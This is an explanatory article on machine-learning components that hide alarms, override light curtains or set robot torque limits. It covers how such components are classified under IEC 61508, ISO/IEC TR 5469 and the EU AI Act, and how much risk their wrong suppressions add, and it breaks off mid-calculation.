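# Machine learning that suppresses alarms, overrides interlocks or sets torque limits in industrial equipment

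## What do alarms, interlocks and torque limits do, and where does a learned component act on them?

Factories, process plants and warehouses use protective devices to warn people about dangerous equipment, stop it or restrain it. An alarm alerts an operator to an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. An interlock prevents or stops a hazardous action unless set conditions hold. For example, it can keep a press from closing while its guard door is open. A torque limit caps the turning force that a motor may apply at a joint, which limits how hard a robot arm can push. Engineers have traditionally written the rules behind these devices by hand, as fixed thresholds and simple logic. With machine learning, they can instead train a component on data and use its output to determine whether the protection acts or how strict it is. Such a component, called a *learned gate*, may be an anomaly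 detector that hides alarms, a classifier that overrides an interlock, or a reinforcement-learning policy that sets torque limits.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with this sort of active protection. Its central document is the international standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998. The standard defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, such as gas under pressure. A hazard injures people only if a hazardous event exposes them to it. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a washing machine. The hazards are the rotating drum and the water, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs.

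A *safety function* brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. The *safe state* is a condition in which the hazard is under control, which doesn't always mean the equipment is off. According to Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an oil and gas facility should shut down, but some chemical plants must keep going until a reaction finishes, because stopping halfway could cause a runaway reaction. A robot's safe state is usually standstill with the drive torque removed.

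A *demand* is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. How often demands come determines how engineers measure reliability. If they come once a year or less, the measure is the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average chance that the function fails when someone needs it. If they come more often, or if the function works continuously, the measure is the *probability of dangerous failure per hour* (PFH). IEC 61508 sorts both into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs):

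| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 2 function in the low-demand column must therefore fail less than once in 100 demands. In the other column, it must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years of non-stop running. A SIL also sets how rigorously people must specify, build and check the function because, as Lundteigen notes, the two probabilities leave out some kinds of failure and give engineers little guidance on software. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and 2 because they combine several protections. Railway signalling uses SIL 4 because it has few other protections.

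Machine builders may choose between IEC 62061, which uses SILs, and ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The two scales correspond roughly. A table from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, pairs level c with SIL 1, d with SIL 2 and e with SIL 3.

### A chemical reactor, from control valve to relief valve

One example is the simulated plant in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), where a heated reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen gas. If the hydrogen cannot leave fast enough, the pressure climbs. The plant's thresholds suit the simulation and do not come from a formal hazard study.

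First, ordinary process control holds the reactor near 3.0 bar by opening and closing a vent valve. If the pressure still rises, an alarm sounds before the pressure reaches the protective limits, giving an operator a chance to correct it. The operator must notice the alarm, work out the cause, choose an action and carry it out, and the reactor then needs time to respond. All of this must happen between the upset and the hazardous event, an interval that Lundteigen (2026), in *Control Rooms, Alarm and Utility Systems*, calls the process safety time.

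At 4.00 bar an automatic interlock cuts the heating and fully opens both the vent and a separate blowdown valve. It leaves the feed running because the incoming liquid still absorbs heat. At 4.35 bar a further interlock also throttles the feed to 40% and stops the plant. The relief valve acts last. In a real plant it is typically a mechanical device with no electronics, pushed open by the pressure itself, so it has no SIL. If it fails too, the vessel may leak or burst, and the remaining protections are gas detection, firefighting and evacuation.

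One fault in the simulation shows why engineers want these layers to be independent. A pressure sensor starts to read 1.2 bar low. The controller keeps the reading at 3.0 bar, so the true pressure rises towards 4.2 bar. Any alarm on the same sensor stays silent, but the interlock has its own measurement and trips at 4.00 bar. Independence also lets engineers multiply the layers' failure probabilities. In an example from Lundteigen, a tank faces overpressure once a year, its interlock fails once in 100 demands and its relief valve once in 10, so overpressure gets past both about once in 1,000 years. The multiplication is wrong if one fault can disable both. The alarm layer is only weakly independent even without machine learning, because the operator usually depends on the control system for both information and the means to act.

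A learned gate for alarms sits between the alarm logic and the operator's screen. When the pressure crosses its alarm limit, the logic raises the alarm, but if the model scores the state of the plant as unremarkable, the alarm does not appear on the main display. The gate does not change the pressure, but the operator loses the minutes available to act before the interlock responds at 4.00 bar. The more plant safety depends on the operator responding to the alarm, the more the gate itself is a piece of safety equipment.

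### A robot cell, from guard door to torque limit

One example is a fenced cell in which a robot arm stacks boxes on pallets. People enter through a guard door, and a switch on the door removes power from the drives when it opens. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, describes a dangerous failure in which someone opens the door and the hazard inside does not stop. Finished pallets leave through a gap in the fence. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams, runs across the gap and stops the robot when anything interrupts a beam.

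Some work requires a person inside the fence with the robot powered, for instance to teach it new positions. A speed limit then keeps the arm slow enough for the person to get clear. The torque limit covers the case where the arm touches someone anyway. Force at the point of contact is roughly torque divided by the length of the lever, so a joint limited to 60 newton metres, pressing at half a metre from its axis, exerts about 120 newtons. Raise the limit to 90 and the same contact exerts 180. (The figures are illustrative, and they ignore gravity and the momentum of a moving arm, which can make an impact a good deal worse.)

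In the reactor, the protection layers act one after another on the same rising pressure. In the cell, each protection covers a different way a person can come into contact with the arm, so a working light curtain doesn't protect someone already inside the fence. The cell's protections are also needed far more often. People may open the door several times a shift, which puts the door interlock in the PFH column.

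A learned gate can attach to this cell in two places. A classifier can sit between the light curtain and the stop command. If something breaks a beam and the classifier labels the camera image "pallet", the stop command is never sent. A reinforcement-learning policy can also sit upstream of the drive controller and set the torque limit that the controller enforces. The drive still stays within the limit, but the limit may now be too high to protect anyone. This error is harder to spot than a skipped stop, which happens at a definite moment and can leave a log entry.

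In all these cases the dangerous error is a *wrong suppression*, in which the gate blocks or relaxes the protection during a real demand. The opposite error is a *spurious trip*, in which the protection acts when there is no hazard.

### Why firms want a gate at all

Spurious trips and useless alarms are common, and they cost money. *The Alarm Shelving eBook*, from the functional-safety consultancy exida, describes how nuisance alarms overload operators, who learn to ignore alarms in general. Elkem's metal works at Bremanger in Norway once had 5,000 alarms a day, or one every seventeen seconds. According to Lundteigen, a new control room with better prioritising and filtering brought the number below 140. The load is worse during a process upset, because one fault can set off hundreds of alarms at once.

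Needless stops result partly from good design. Safety devices generally go to their safe state when they lose power or signal, so a broken wire can halt a healthy plant. Stops are expensive. In the simulated plant, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when nobody intervened, and Vyas and Mercangöz put the total loss at $399,000 under their assumed prices. Those stops had real causes, but a needless stop also halts production. It can also be dangerous, just as an airbag that fires during normal driving may cause a crash.

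The complaint about torque limits is that they slow the robot down. An engineer who must set one fixed limit sets it for the worst case, and the robot then works under that limit even when nobody is near it. A policy that loosens the limit when the cell is empty could shorten cycle times.

### Muting, bypass, shelving and suppression

Plants had several accepted ways of suspending their own protections long before machine learning. In *muting*, the safety control system itself suspends a protection automatically and temporarily. For example, it identifies a pallet by the order in which the pallet covers sensors on the conveyor, and ignores the light curtain until the pallet has passed. A *bypass* deliberately takes a safety function out of service, usually for maintenance. For example, operators testing a pressure transmitter inhibit the shutdown it would otherwise trigger. IEC 61508 requires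 the plant to monitor every such outage, and Lundteigen adds that operators must keep other measures in force until it ends.

The other two terms, *shelving* and *suppression*, apply only to alarms. In shelving, an operator manually hides one alarm until a timer brings it back. Suppression is automatic and follows rules that engineers set in advance, for example hiding low-flow alarms from a pump on standby. Definitions differ on what happens to a suppressed alarm. In *Principles for alarm systems design*, a suppressed alarm disappears from the main displays but remains available at a more detailed level, while a filtered alarm is unavailable to the operator anywhere. In *Alarm shelving and suppression*, which covers the control-room software WinCC OA, "suppression by design" is a setting that prevents the alarm from arising. When a model hides alarms, this difference determines whether anyone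 can later find out what it hid.

An anomaly detector that hides alarms suppresses them using a learned rule instead of a written one. A classifier that overrides a light curtain does the same job as muting, but it classifies an image instead of checking for a fixed sequence of sensor signals. Written rules also go wrong, and Lundteigen warns that any filter may remove an alarm the operator needed, but an engineer can read a written rule and see what it will do.

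### The three kinds of model

An *anomaly detector* learns what normal data look like and scores new data by their distance from normal. The monitor in Vyas and Mercangöz is typical, although it flags trouble and does not hide alarms. It was trained on 3,040 snapshots of normal running, about 25 hours' worth, each containing 42 numbers (34 process measurements and 8 controller outputs). It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which those numbers usually vary together. Monitors of this type commonly check whether a new snapshot lies unusually far out along those directions and whether it departs from them. A low score means that the snapshot resembles the training data, which does not guarantee that the plant is safe, so a gate that hides alarms whenever the score is low may hide them when the plant is unsafe.

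A *classifier* assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "person" or "pallet". People first label many example images, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model produces a score for each category, and someone must choose the threshold that turns the score into a decision. If the gate overrides the stop whenever "pallet" scores above 0.6, the cell will stop less often than with a threshold of 0.99, but the gate will also mistake more people for pallets.

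A *reinforcement-learning policy* is a rule that maps observations to actions. Here, it maps joint positions, speeds and load to a torque limit. The training program is not given the correct actions, so it tries different ones, usually in a simulator, computes a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. An engineer might reward boxes moved per minute and subtract a penalty for excessive contact force. Because training optimizes only this reward, the policy's safety depends on whether the simulator and the penalty capture what hurts a person.

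### Why a trained model's errors are systematic

Functional safety distinguishes two kinds of failure. A *random hardware failure* happens when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time, as when a relay contact welds shut. Engineers can measure the rate of such failures across thousands of relays and control it with duplicate parts and regular tests. A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from some cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors will remove it. Software bugs are the standard example. In the 1980s, as programmable controllers began to replace relays, engineers worried that a bug could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered it. IEC 61508 addressed this concern with strict requirements for how people specify, write and check safety software.

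A trained model's errors belong in the same category as software bugs, because they occur without any part having broken. Suppose a classifier labels a crouching worker in grey overalls as a pallet. It will repeat the error whenever it is given the same image, and so will an identical copy in the next cell, so a second copy is useless as a backup. The cause usually lies in the training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that a model is wrong about important cases missing from its data, and that more training on common cases can make it less accurate on rare ones. A reviewer cannot find the fault by checking the model against its specification because, as Lundteigen observes, the specification exists only implicitly, in the data.

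The classifier's error rate depends as much on the mix of images as on the classifier itself. These errors can look random in practice, because an engineer can run the classifier on 100,000 images, count the mistakes and quote a rate, much as for a relay. But if the staff get new overalls or the cell moves next to a window, the rate can change overnight even though no component has failed.

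## When does a learned component count as part of safety?

IEC 61508 sets requirements for safety functions but not for most other software, so suppliers and plants need to know whether a learned gate is part of a safety function. The standard defines a safety function by its hazardous event and its safe state, regardless of which parts carry it out. In the robot cell without a gate, the rule is "if something breaks a beam, stop the robot". With the gate, it becomes "if something breaks a beam and the classifier does not label it a pallet, stop the robot". That rule is now the safety function, and nobody can state or check it without the classifier. A component that can stop a safety function from acting is therefore part of that function, even if its supplier describes it otherwise.

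An engineer can test whether a learned component counts as part of safety by assuming that it gives its worst output at the worst moment. Suppose the light curtain, the wiring and the drive all work, but a person walks through the gap and the classifier outputs "pallet". The robot keeps moving, so the classifier is part of safety, as the curtain and the drive are. A model that predicts how many pallets the cell will finish by the end of the shift is not, because the robot still stops for a person however wrong the prediction is.

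### "It only optimises"

A classifier that can disable a light curtain and a stop circuit should count as part of the safety system, even if engineers designated only the light curtain and stop circuit as safety equipment. A supplier may argue that the product only optimises production or assists the operator, and the wording of IEC 61508 gives this argument some support. The standard defines a safety-related system as a "designated" system that is "intended" to achieve the necessary safety integrity, as quoted in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469. Read literally, this definition excludes a classifier that nobody designated as safety equipment.

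"Optimises" describes the benefit of a learned gate. The classifier saves production time only by cancelling stop commands, so the same output creates both the benefit and the danger.

Claiming that a component "assists" a person is a better defence, provided the person still has the information. If a filter greys out a suspected nuisance alarm instead of removing it from the display, the operator can still disagree with the filter. Even greying out may fail during a process upset, when hundreds of alarms arrive and operators have no time to check the grey ones. TR 5469 also warns that human oversight sometimes reduces risk too little and can add risks of its own. Its example is a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car without knowing that there is black ice on the road.

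The supplier's best point is that other protections remain. If the filter hides a pressure alarm, the reactor's interlock still trips at 4.00 bar. The functional argument needs a limit here, because a badly tuned pressure controller also makes accidents more likely, yet engineers usually treat a controller as a source of demands on the safety functions behind it rather than as a safety function itself. The same might apply to a filter, so a yes-or-no answer is too coarse.

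### The usage levels of TR 5469

TR 5469 offers a finer scale, which it presents as an example of a classification and not as a requirement. It grades an application by where the AI technology sits:

| Usage level | Position of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where automated decisions are possible |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions, for example as a diagnostic |
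| B1 | Only in the development of the safety system, for a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Only in the development of the safety system, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it |
| D | Outside the safety function, with segregation and behaviour control that prevent any effect on it |

The example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Suppose the reactor has ten pressure upsets a year and the operators, warned by the alarm, correct nine of them. The interlock then faces one demand a year. If a filter hides the alarm every time, the interlock may face ten. At ten demands a year, the interlock has ten times as many chances to fail, even though it hasn't been changed. It also moves from the PFD column to the PFH column, because demands come more than once a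 year.

Level C also covers AI techniques that clearly add risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. This matters for the supplier's point about remaining protections, because a filter that can hide an alarm is hard to place at level C if the plant's risk assessment relies on the operator seeing that alarm.

Level D requires a barrier, and a supplier's assurance that the product is separate is not enough. TR 5469 gives the examples of a sandbox and a hypervisor, which confine software so that it cannot interfere with other programs on the same computer.

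### The technology classes

The scheme's other axis grades the technology by how far known methods can assure it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that fill the gap. For class III, engineers cannot identify requirements and methods that would fill it.

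One product can contain components of different classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a neural network whose C++ libraries are class I because people can review them like any other code. The deep-learning model that runs on those libraries is more likely class II or III. A model's class depends largely on whether people can understand its parameters. A simple linear function can be class I if an engineer sets its coefficients by hand. A trained model can also be class I if people analyse and verify its parameters after training.

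By this standard, the reactor's principal component analysis is a candidate for class I or II, since its arithmetic is linear and open to inspection, although inspection cannot show that a plant state with a low score is safe. A deep image classifier is class II at best, and only if its developers can name methods that make up for what inspection cannot show ("What evidence can show that the error rate is low enough?" covers the candidate methods). A reinforcement-learning policy could be in any class, depending on its form. A policy stored as a large neural network has the same problem as the image classifier, but an engineer can check a frozen table of torque limits for each joint and speed line by line.

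At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts are enough for technology of any class. At every other level, including C, TR 5469 listed no adequate methods for class III when it was published in 2024. Later methods could change this, but for now a plant has no recognised way to justify using a class III model that affects a safety function, even indirectly.

The same table allows online learning, in which a model keeps changing while in use, only at level D. Another passage in TR 5469 is less strict and calls only for very careful consideration before using such systems at levels A to C. The table is the safer guide, because earlier test results may not apply to a model that has since changed.

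### How the wiring changes the level

The scheme classifies the same trained model differently depending on which of the three kinds of gate it is used for. The classifications below follow from its definitions and are not examples from TR 5469.

The anomaly detector is at level A1 if it can remove a pressure alarm from the operator's display and the plant counts the operator's response as one of its protections. If the plant does not count that response and relies on the interlock and the relief valve instead, the detector is at level C, because it only changes how often the interlock has to act. It is at level D if it reads a copy of the alarm log over a one-way link, so that engineers can look for nuisance alarms the next day, and has no means of writing to the alarm system. If engineers use its findings to rewrite the alarm rules, the detector re-enters the scheme as a development tool,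 at level B1 if those rules belong to a safety function.

A classifier wired between the light curtain and the stop command is at level A1. If the cell instead keeps its conventional muting, and the classifier can only cancel the muting when it detects a person, the classifier's worst error leaves the cell as safe as with conventional muting alone. If conventional muting was already safe enough, the classifier is at level C, as an addition whose failure is not critical. A camera model that detects dirt on the curtain's lenses and reports it to maintenance is a diagnostic, at level A2. TR 5469 adds that the evaluation of a diagnostic depends on its role, since some are critical to safety and others contribute little.

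The torque policy's level depends on whether its output is the limit that protects people. If the drive enforces whatever limit the policy outputs, the policy is at level A1. If the policy can only set values below a fixed safety limit, and that limit alone keeps contact forces acceptable, the policy is at level C. Level D would be hard to defend, because the policy still affects how often the arm reaches the fixed limit. If engineers use reinforcement learning in a simulator to find good limits, then freeze the results in a table and verify them, the learning is at level B1. A neural network trained in the simulator and then run on the robot is still at A1, because it sets the limits during operation.

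A component's level can change without anyone retraining the model. An integrator may switch a filter from greying out alarms to hiding them, or a plant may revise its risk assessment and begin to rely on an alarm it previously treated as a convenience. In both cases the detector can move from level C to A1 with the same error rate. Conversely, a plant that cannot justify a class III classifier at A1 may be able to use it at D. "Which designs stop the component's mistakes from causing harm?" describes the architectures that allow this.

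### The European definition of a safety component

The EU's AI Act uses a similar test for a different purpose, which is to decide whether an AI system in a regulated product is "high-risk" and so subject to the Act's stricter rules. The system is high-risk if it is a *safety component* of the product or the product itself, and if product law also requires a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the meaning of "safety component" in three places.

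- **Article 3(14)** gives two alternative tests. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The amendment ties the first test to the component's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce such risks.
- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
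- **Article 6(1b)** overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

Article 3(14) therefore contains a purpose test and a failure test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the difference. The main evidence for the purpose test is the instructions, technical documentation and promotional material, which the supplier controls. For the failure test, it is the system's architecture and failure modes. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the draft is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft was also published in May, before the amendment became law, but the amendment did not change the wording of the failure test, so the Commission's reading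 of it remains useful.

### An alarm filter sold as an efficiency tool

Suppose a supplier markets an anomaly detector as a way to cut operators' workload and does not mention protecting people in the manual. Under the purpose test, the detector does not fulfil a safety function, because the supplier decides its intended purpose. The supplier can then cite Article 6(1a), which lists both user assistance and efficiency.

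That exclusion covers only systems used *solely* for *non-safety* aspects of those activities. It clearly covers a filter that handles only low-stock warnings from a label printer, but probably not one that can hide a reactor's high-pressure alarm, since the efficiency comes from hiding safety information.

Even if the exclusion applies, Article 6(1b) makes the filter a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission's draft counts false negatives, misclassification and drift as failures. It treats endangerment as an increase in hazard, and one of its examples, an AI system that "prevents a protective response", fairly describes a filter that hides an alarm from the operator who should act on it. A similar case in the draft is an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance for efficient combustion. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is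 a safety component if the appliance's design allows a malfunction to produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire.

The supplier's strongest remaining argument is that a hidden alarm interrupts production but endangers nobody if the interlock reliably stops the reactor. The draft also supports this argument, because it requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger. But a filter that multiplies the demands on the interlock does increase the hazard, if only slightly. A filter at level C could therefore be a safety component in EU law even though TR 5469 places it outside the safety function. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this, and until a court sets one, a supplier who relies on the interlock is taking a legal risk.

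### Recital 7 and the failure test

The supplier can also cite recital 7 of the European Union's amending regulation, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims. According to the recital, the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, and a safety function should be an intended purpose that the provider determines. Taken alone, this would let a supplier avoid the definition by describing a gate as an optimiser.

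The articles do not go that far. Recital 7 introduces its clarifications with "First" and explains the safety function, but it contains no second point and does not discuss the failure test. A recital can guide how an article is read but cannot cancel it, and Article 6(1b) expressly applies "notwithstanding" the exclusion. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary of the adopted text, supports this reading, since it describes relief for products that only assist or optimise, provided their failure poses no health or safety risk. The better view is that a gate's intended purpose can bring it within the definition but cannot keep it out. Recital 7 may still influence how much danger a court requires before it applies the failure test.

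Trade unions worry about where further narrowing would lead. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), which presents the position of the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, leaving the driver to brake just in time. Under the present text, automatic emergency braking should qualify because its purpose is to prevent collisions. If the supplier called it driver assistance, however, whether it qualified would depend on the failure test, and the supplier could argue that a missed braking leaves people no worse off than an ordinary forklift would. The counterargument is that drivers come to rely on the system. The supplier could not argue this for a learned gate, because the gate's error makes things worse than having no AI at all. Without the filter the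 alarm would have appeared, and without the classifier the robot would have stopped.

One of the European Commission's examples of a safety function is a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. A supplier could sell nearly the same camera and model to avoid needless stops for pallets. The purpose test might separate the two products, but under the failure test the second also counts as part of safety wherever its mistake can keep the robot moving towards a person. The same applies to a torque policy sold to shorten cycle times if it can raise the limit above a safe force. If a fixed safety limit prevents that, the supplier has a good case for the exclusion.

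Damage to property is less clear, because Article 3(14) mentions persons or property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A torque policy that could wreck a gearbox in an empty cell might meet the general definition, but be excluded as an optimiser and not qualify for the exception.

A gate that is a safety component is high-risk only if it also meets the other conditions. For the alarm filter, it is often hard to identify the product it is a component of. Under the European Commission's draft, a software add-on or a remote service can qualify, and pressure equipment is among the regulated products, but a supplier of control-room software may deny that its filter is part of a pressure vessel. Infrastructure has a separate route, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists safety components used to manage the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.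 A filter in a gas network's control room could come under that heading, but the same filter in the acetone plant would have to qualify through product law. For robots and other machinery, the 2026 amendment moved the detailed duties into separate machinery legislation (see "What do standards and the law require?").

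## How much risk does a wrong decision by the learned component add?

A learned gate can add risk directly, by stopping a protection from acting during a real demand, or indirectly, by making demands more frequent. Both effects are simple to calculate, but the gate's error rate on real demands is hard to find and can be far worse than the supplier's quoted accuracy suggests.

### The failure probability of a gated function

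Suppose a safety function fails on demand with probability PFD_0 before anyone adds a gate. Let *s* be the chance that the gate wrongly suppresses the function when a real demand occurs. The gated function then fails if the original equipment has failed (probability PFD_0), or if the equipment works (probability 1 − PFD_0) and the gate suppresses it. These two cases cannot happen together, so their probabilities add:

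PFD_total = PFD_0 + (1 − PFD_0) × *s*

The table applies this to a function with a PFD_0 of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band, and one demand a year.

| *s* | PFD_total | Band | Average time between hazardous events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 0.002 | SIL 2 | 500 years |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | SIL 2 | 330 years |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | SIL 1 | 83 years |
| 0.05 | 0.052 | SIL 1 | 19 years |

A gate that is wrong on 1% of real demands therefore drops the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1 and makes hazardous events six times as frequent. The function stays in the SIL 2 band only if *s* is below about 0.008, or one wrong suppression in 125 real demands. Better hardware can't make up for a bad gate, because PFD_total is at least *s* even if the sensors, wiring and drives never fail. For a torque policy, *s* is the chance that the limit is too high when the arm touches someone.

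The robot cell's light curtain has frequent demands, so it is measured by PFH. If people walk through the gap 50 times a year and the classifier mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a pallet, the robot fails to stop 0.05 times a year, or about 6 times per million hours. Even without hardware failures, that rate is in the SIL 1 band. SIL 2 would allow at most one error in about 5,700 crossings.

Engineers may object to including *s* in this formula. IEC 61508 requires a failure probability only for random hardware failures, so a strict reading would leave out a trained model's errors, which are systematic. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) argue for counting both kinds because systematic failures can dominate the total. Their handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, which is widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, adds a second term to the PFD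 for faults that no routine test reveals and that appear only on a true demand. For example, a valve may close in tests but have an actuator too weak to close it against high process pressure. The gating formula has the same structure, with *s* as the second term.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains why a frozen model can have a probability of failure even though it always gives the same output for the same input. Inputs arrive with certain frequencies, so the probability of failure is the long-run share of inputs on which the model is wrong.

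Suppliers face a further difficulty from layers of protection analysis, in which process plants multiply the failure probabilities of successive protections. According to Lundteigen, engineers using this method give an ordinary control system a failure probability no lower than 0.1, because they cannot argue that it is more reliable than the weakest acceptable safety function. That convention does not cover gates, but the same reasoning applies to them. A supplier who develops a gate as ordinary software and claims *s* = 0.001 is claiming a probability a hundred times lower than the convention would allow. With *s* = 0.1, the function in the table would be just outside even the SIL 1 band.

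### A filter that is right 99.995% of the time

Suppose a plant has 10,000 alarms a year, of which 10 are real and 9,990 are nuisance alarms. An anomaly detector suppresses 95% of the nuisance alarms and 5% of the real ones, so *s* is 0.05. It hides about 9,490 nuisance alarms a year and, on average, one real alarm every two years. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that about 99.995% of the alarms it suppresses are nuisance alarms.

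The high percentage mostly reflects how rare real alarms are. A filter that hid every alarm without looking at any data would still be right 99.9% of the time, but it would hide every real alarm (*s* = 1). Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The anomaly detector decides correctly on 95% of all alarms, so it scores lower than the filter that hides everything. Of these measures, only *s*, the share of real alarms that the filter hides, belongs in the gating formula, and here it depends on 10 events a year.

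### Why *s* must come from real demands

NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, lecture notes on a reliability textbook by Marvin Rausand, define the ordinary PFD as the probability that the system cannot perform its function at a given time, "irrespective of whether a demand occurs or not". This works for a relay that has welded shut, since it stays stuck whether or not there is an emergency. But a gate's output depends on its input, which may be very different in an emergency than in normal operation.

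Imagine a camera classifier guarding an area that people rarely enter. In clear air it mistakes a person for a pallet once in 1,000 times, and in steam once in 5. Steam leaks are present for 1% of running time, so the average error rate is about 0.003. With a PFD_0 of 0.002, the total is 0.005, comfortably in SIL 2. But people enter the area largely to repair steam leaks. If half of all entries happen in steam, the error rate on real demands is about 0.1, and the function no longer reaches even SIL 1. The model is the same in both calculations, and only the weighting of the two conditions has changed. (The figures are illustrative.)

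A detector's overall detection rate can hide much worse performance in rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured how many people an object detector found in road images. It found 65% across all conditions, 65% in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. That last sample is small, but if the sightings were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 43%, still well below the overall rate. The fog cases barely affect the overall rate because they make up less than 0.1% of the 24,650 people in the data.

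*CUBICS* addresses this problem by keeping a separate estimate for each situation, with its own uncertainty, and weighting the estimates by how often each situation occurs in operation. For a learned gate, the weights should instead be each situation's share of real demands, because weighting by running hours repeats the mistake in the steam example.

Plants often lack the data to do better. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) compares the problem to airline accidents, since data on a particular failure can exist only if that failure has already happened, and even then may be incomplete. Simulated faults can fill the gap, but then *s* is only as good as the simulator. Nor should a plant rely on the supplier's estimate without checking it. Hauge and colleagues report that predicted failure rates for conventional safety equipment are often ten or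 more times lower than those seen in operation, partly because the predictions leave out systematic failures. ("What evidence can show that the error rate is low enough?" covers how many tests it takes to establish *s*.)

### When one cause defeats two protections

If the gate and the function it controls fail from the same cause, PFD_total hardly changes, because either failure alone is enough to lose the protection. With failure probabilities of 0.002 for the equipment and 0.01 for the gate, the total is about 0.012 if the failures are independent and 0.01 if every equipment failure coincides with a wrong suppression. The shared cause therefore lowers the total slightly, provided the two individual figures are correct.

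A wrong decision by the learned component is more dangerous when its cause also affects the next layer of protection. Suppose an alarm filter hides one real alarm in 100 and the interlock behind it fails once in 500 demands. If the failures are independent, both occur in one upset in 50,000. Now suppose the filter and interlock share a pressure sensor, and a low reading from it causes a tenth of the wrong suppressions and also disables the interlock. Both then fail in about one upset in 1,000, fifty times as often, although neither component's own failure rate has changed.

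The fault that misleads the learned component can also create the demand for protection. In the simulated reactor described earlier, a sensor that read 1.2 bar low made the controller raise the true pressure. A filter that relied on that reading could score the plant as normal because of the fault that was endangering it. *AI on the fast track*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, concludes that only detection entirely independent of the software can identify an unsafe condition that the software has led to. For a learned gate, that independence has to extend to the sensors and, if the next layer is also a model, to the training data.

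### More demands on an unchanged safety function

A learned component can also raise risk by placing more demands on the next protection, as the level C alarm filter did with the interlock. For a safety function with infrequent, brief demands, the rate of hazardous events is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. Suppose a fixed safety function with a PFD of 0.002 cuts the drive power when a robot arm presses too hard. Under the old torque settings, the arm presses too hard once in ten years, so a hazardous event occurs about once in 5,000 years. A reinforcement-learning policy then sets higher torques to save time, and the arm presses too hard once a year. Hazardous events now occur about once in 500 years, although the safety function would still pass every test.

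Tenfold is a slight overestimate in some cases. Hokstad, in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, shows that the average PFD depends on the demand rate if each demand also serves as a test. A demand that exposes a broken part leads to a repair, so the part spends less time broken. In a thesis on systems between low and high demand, Tveit likewise found that the standard formulas overestimate risk more as demands become more frequent. In a simple model of a single device with a constant failure rate and annual tests, the increase is about 7.6-fold instead of tenfold. The lower figure is little reassurance, because the demand that reveals the broken part is also the one on which the protection fails. The correction also doesn't apply to a gate's own errors, because a wrong suppression leaves no broken part to replace.

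### When a gate reduces risk

The calculations so far count only the risk the gate adds, but nuisance alarms and spurious trips are dangerous too. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false. As described earlier, operators then get into the habit of ignoring alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf phenomenon. A filter that removes nuisance alarms could therefore help operators respond to the real ones.

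Let *p*_0 be the chance that the operator fails to deal with a real alarm before the plant installs a filter, and *p*_1 the chance of failing to deal with a displayed real alarm afterwards. With the filter, the alarm layer fails with probability *p*_1 + (1 − *p*_1) × *s*. The filter reduces risk if this is less than *p*_0, which means:

*s* < (*p*_0 − *p*_1) / (1 − *p*_1)

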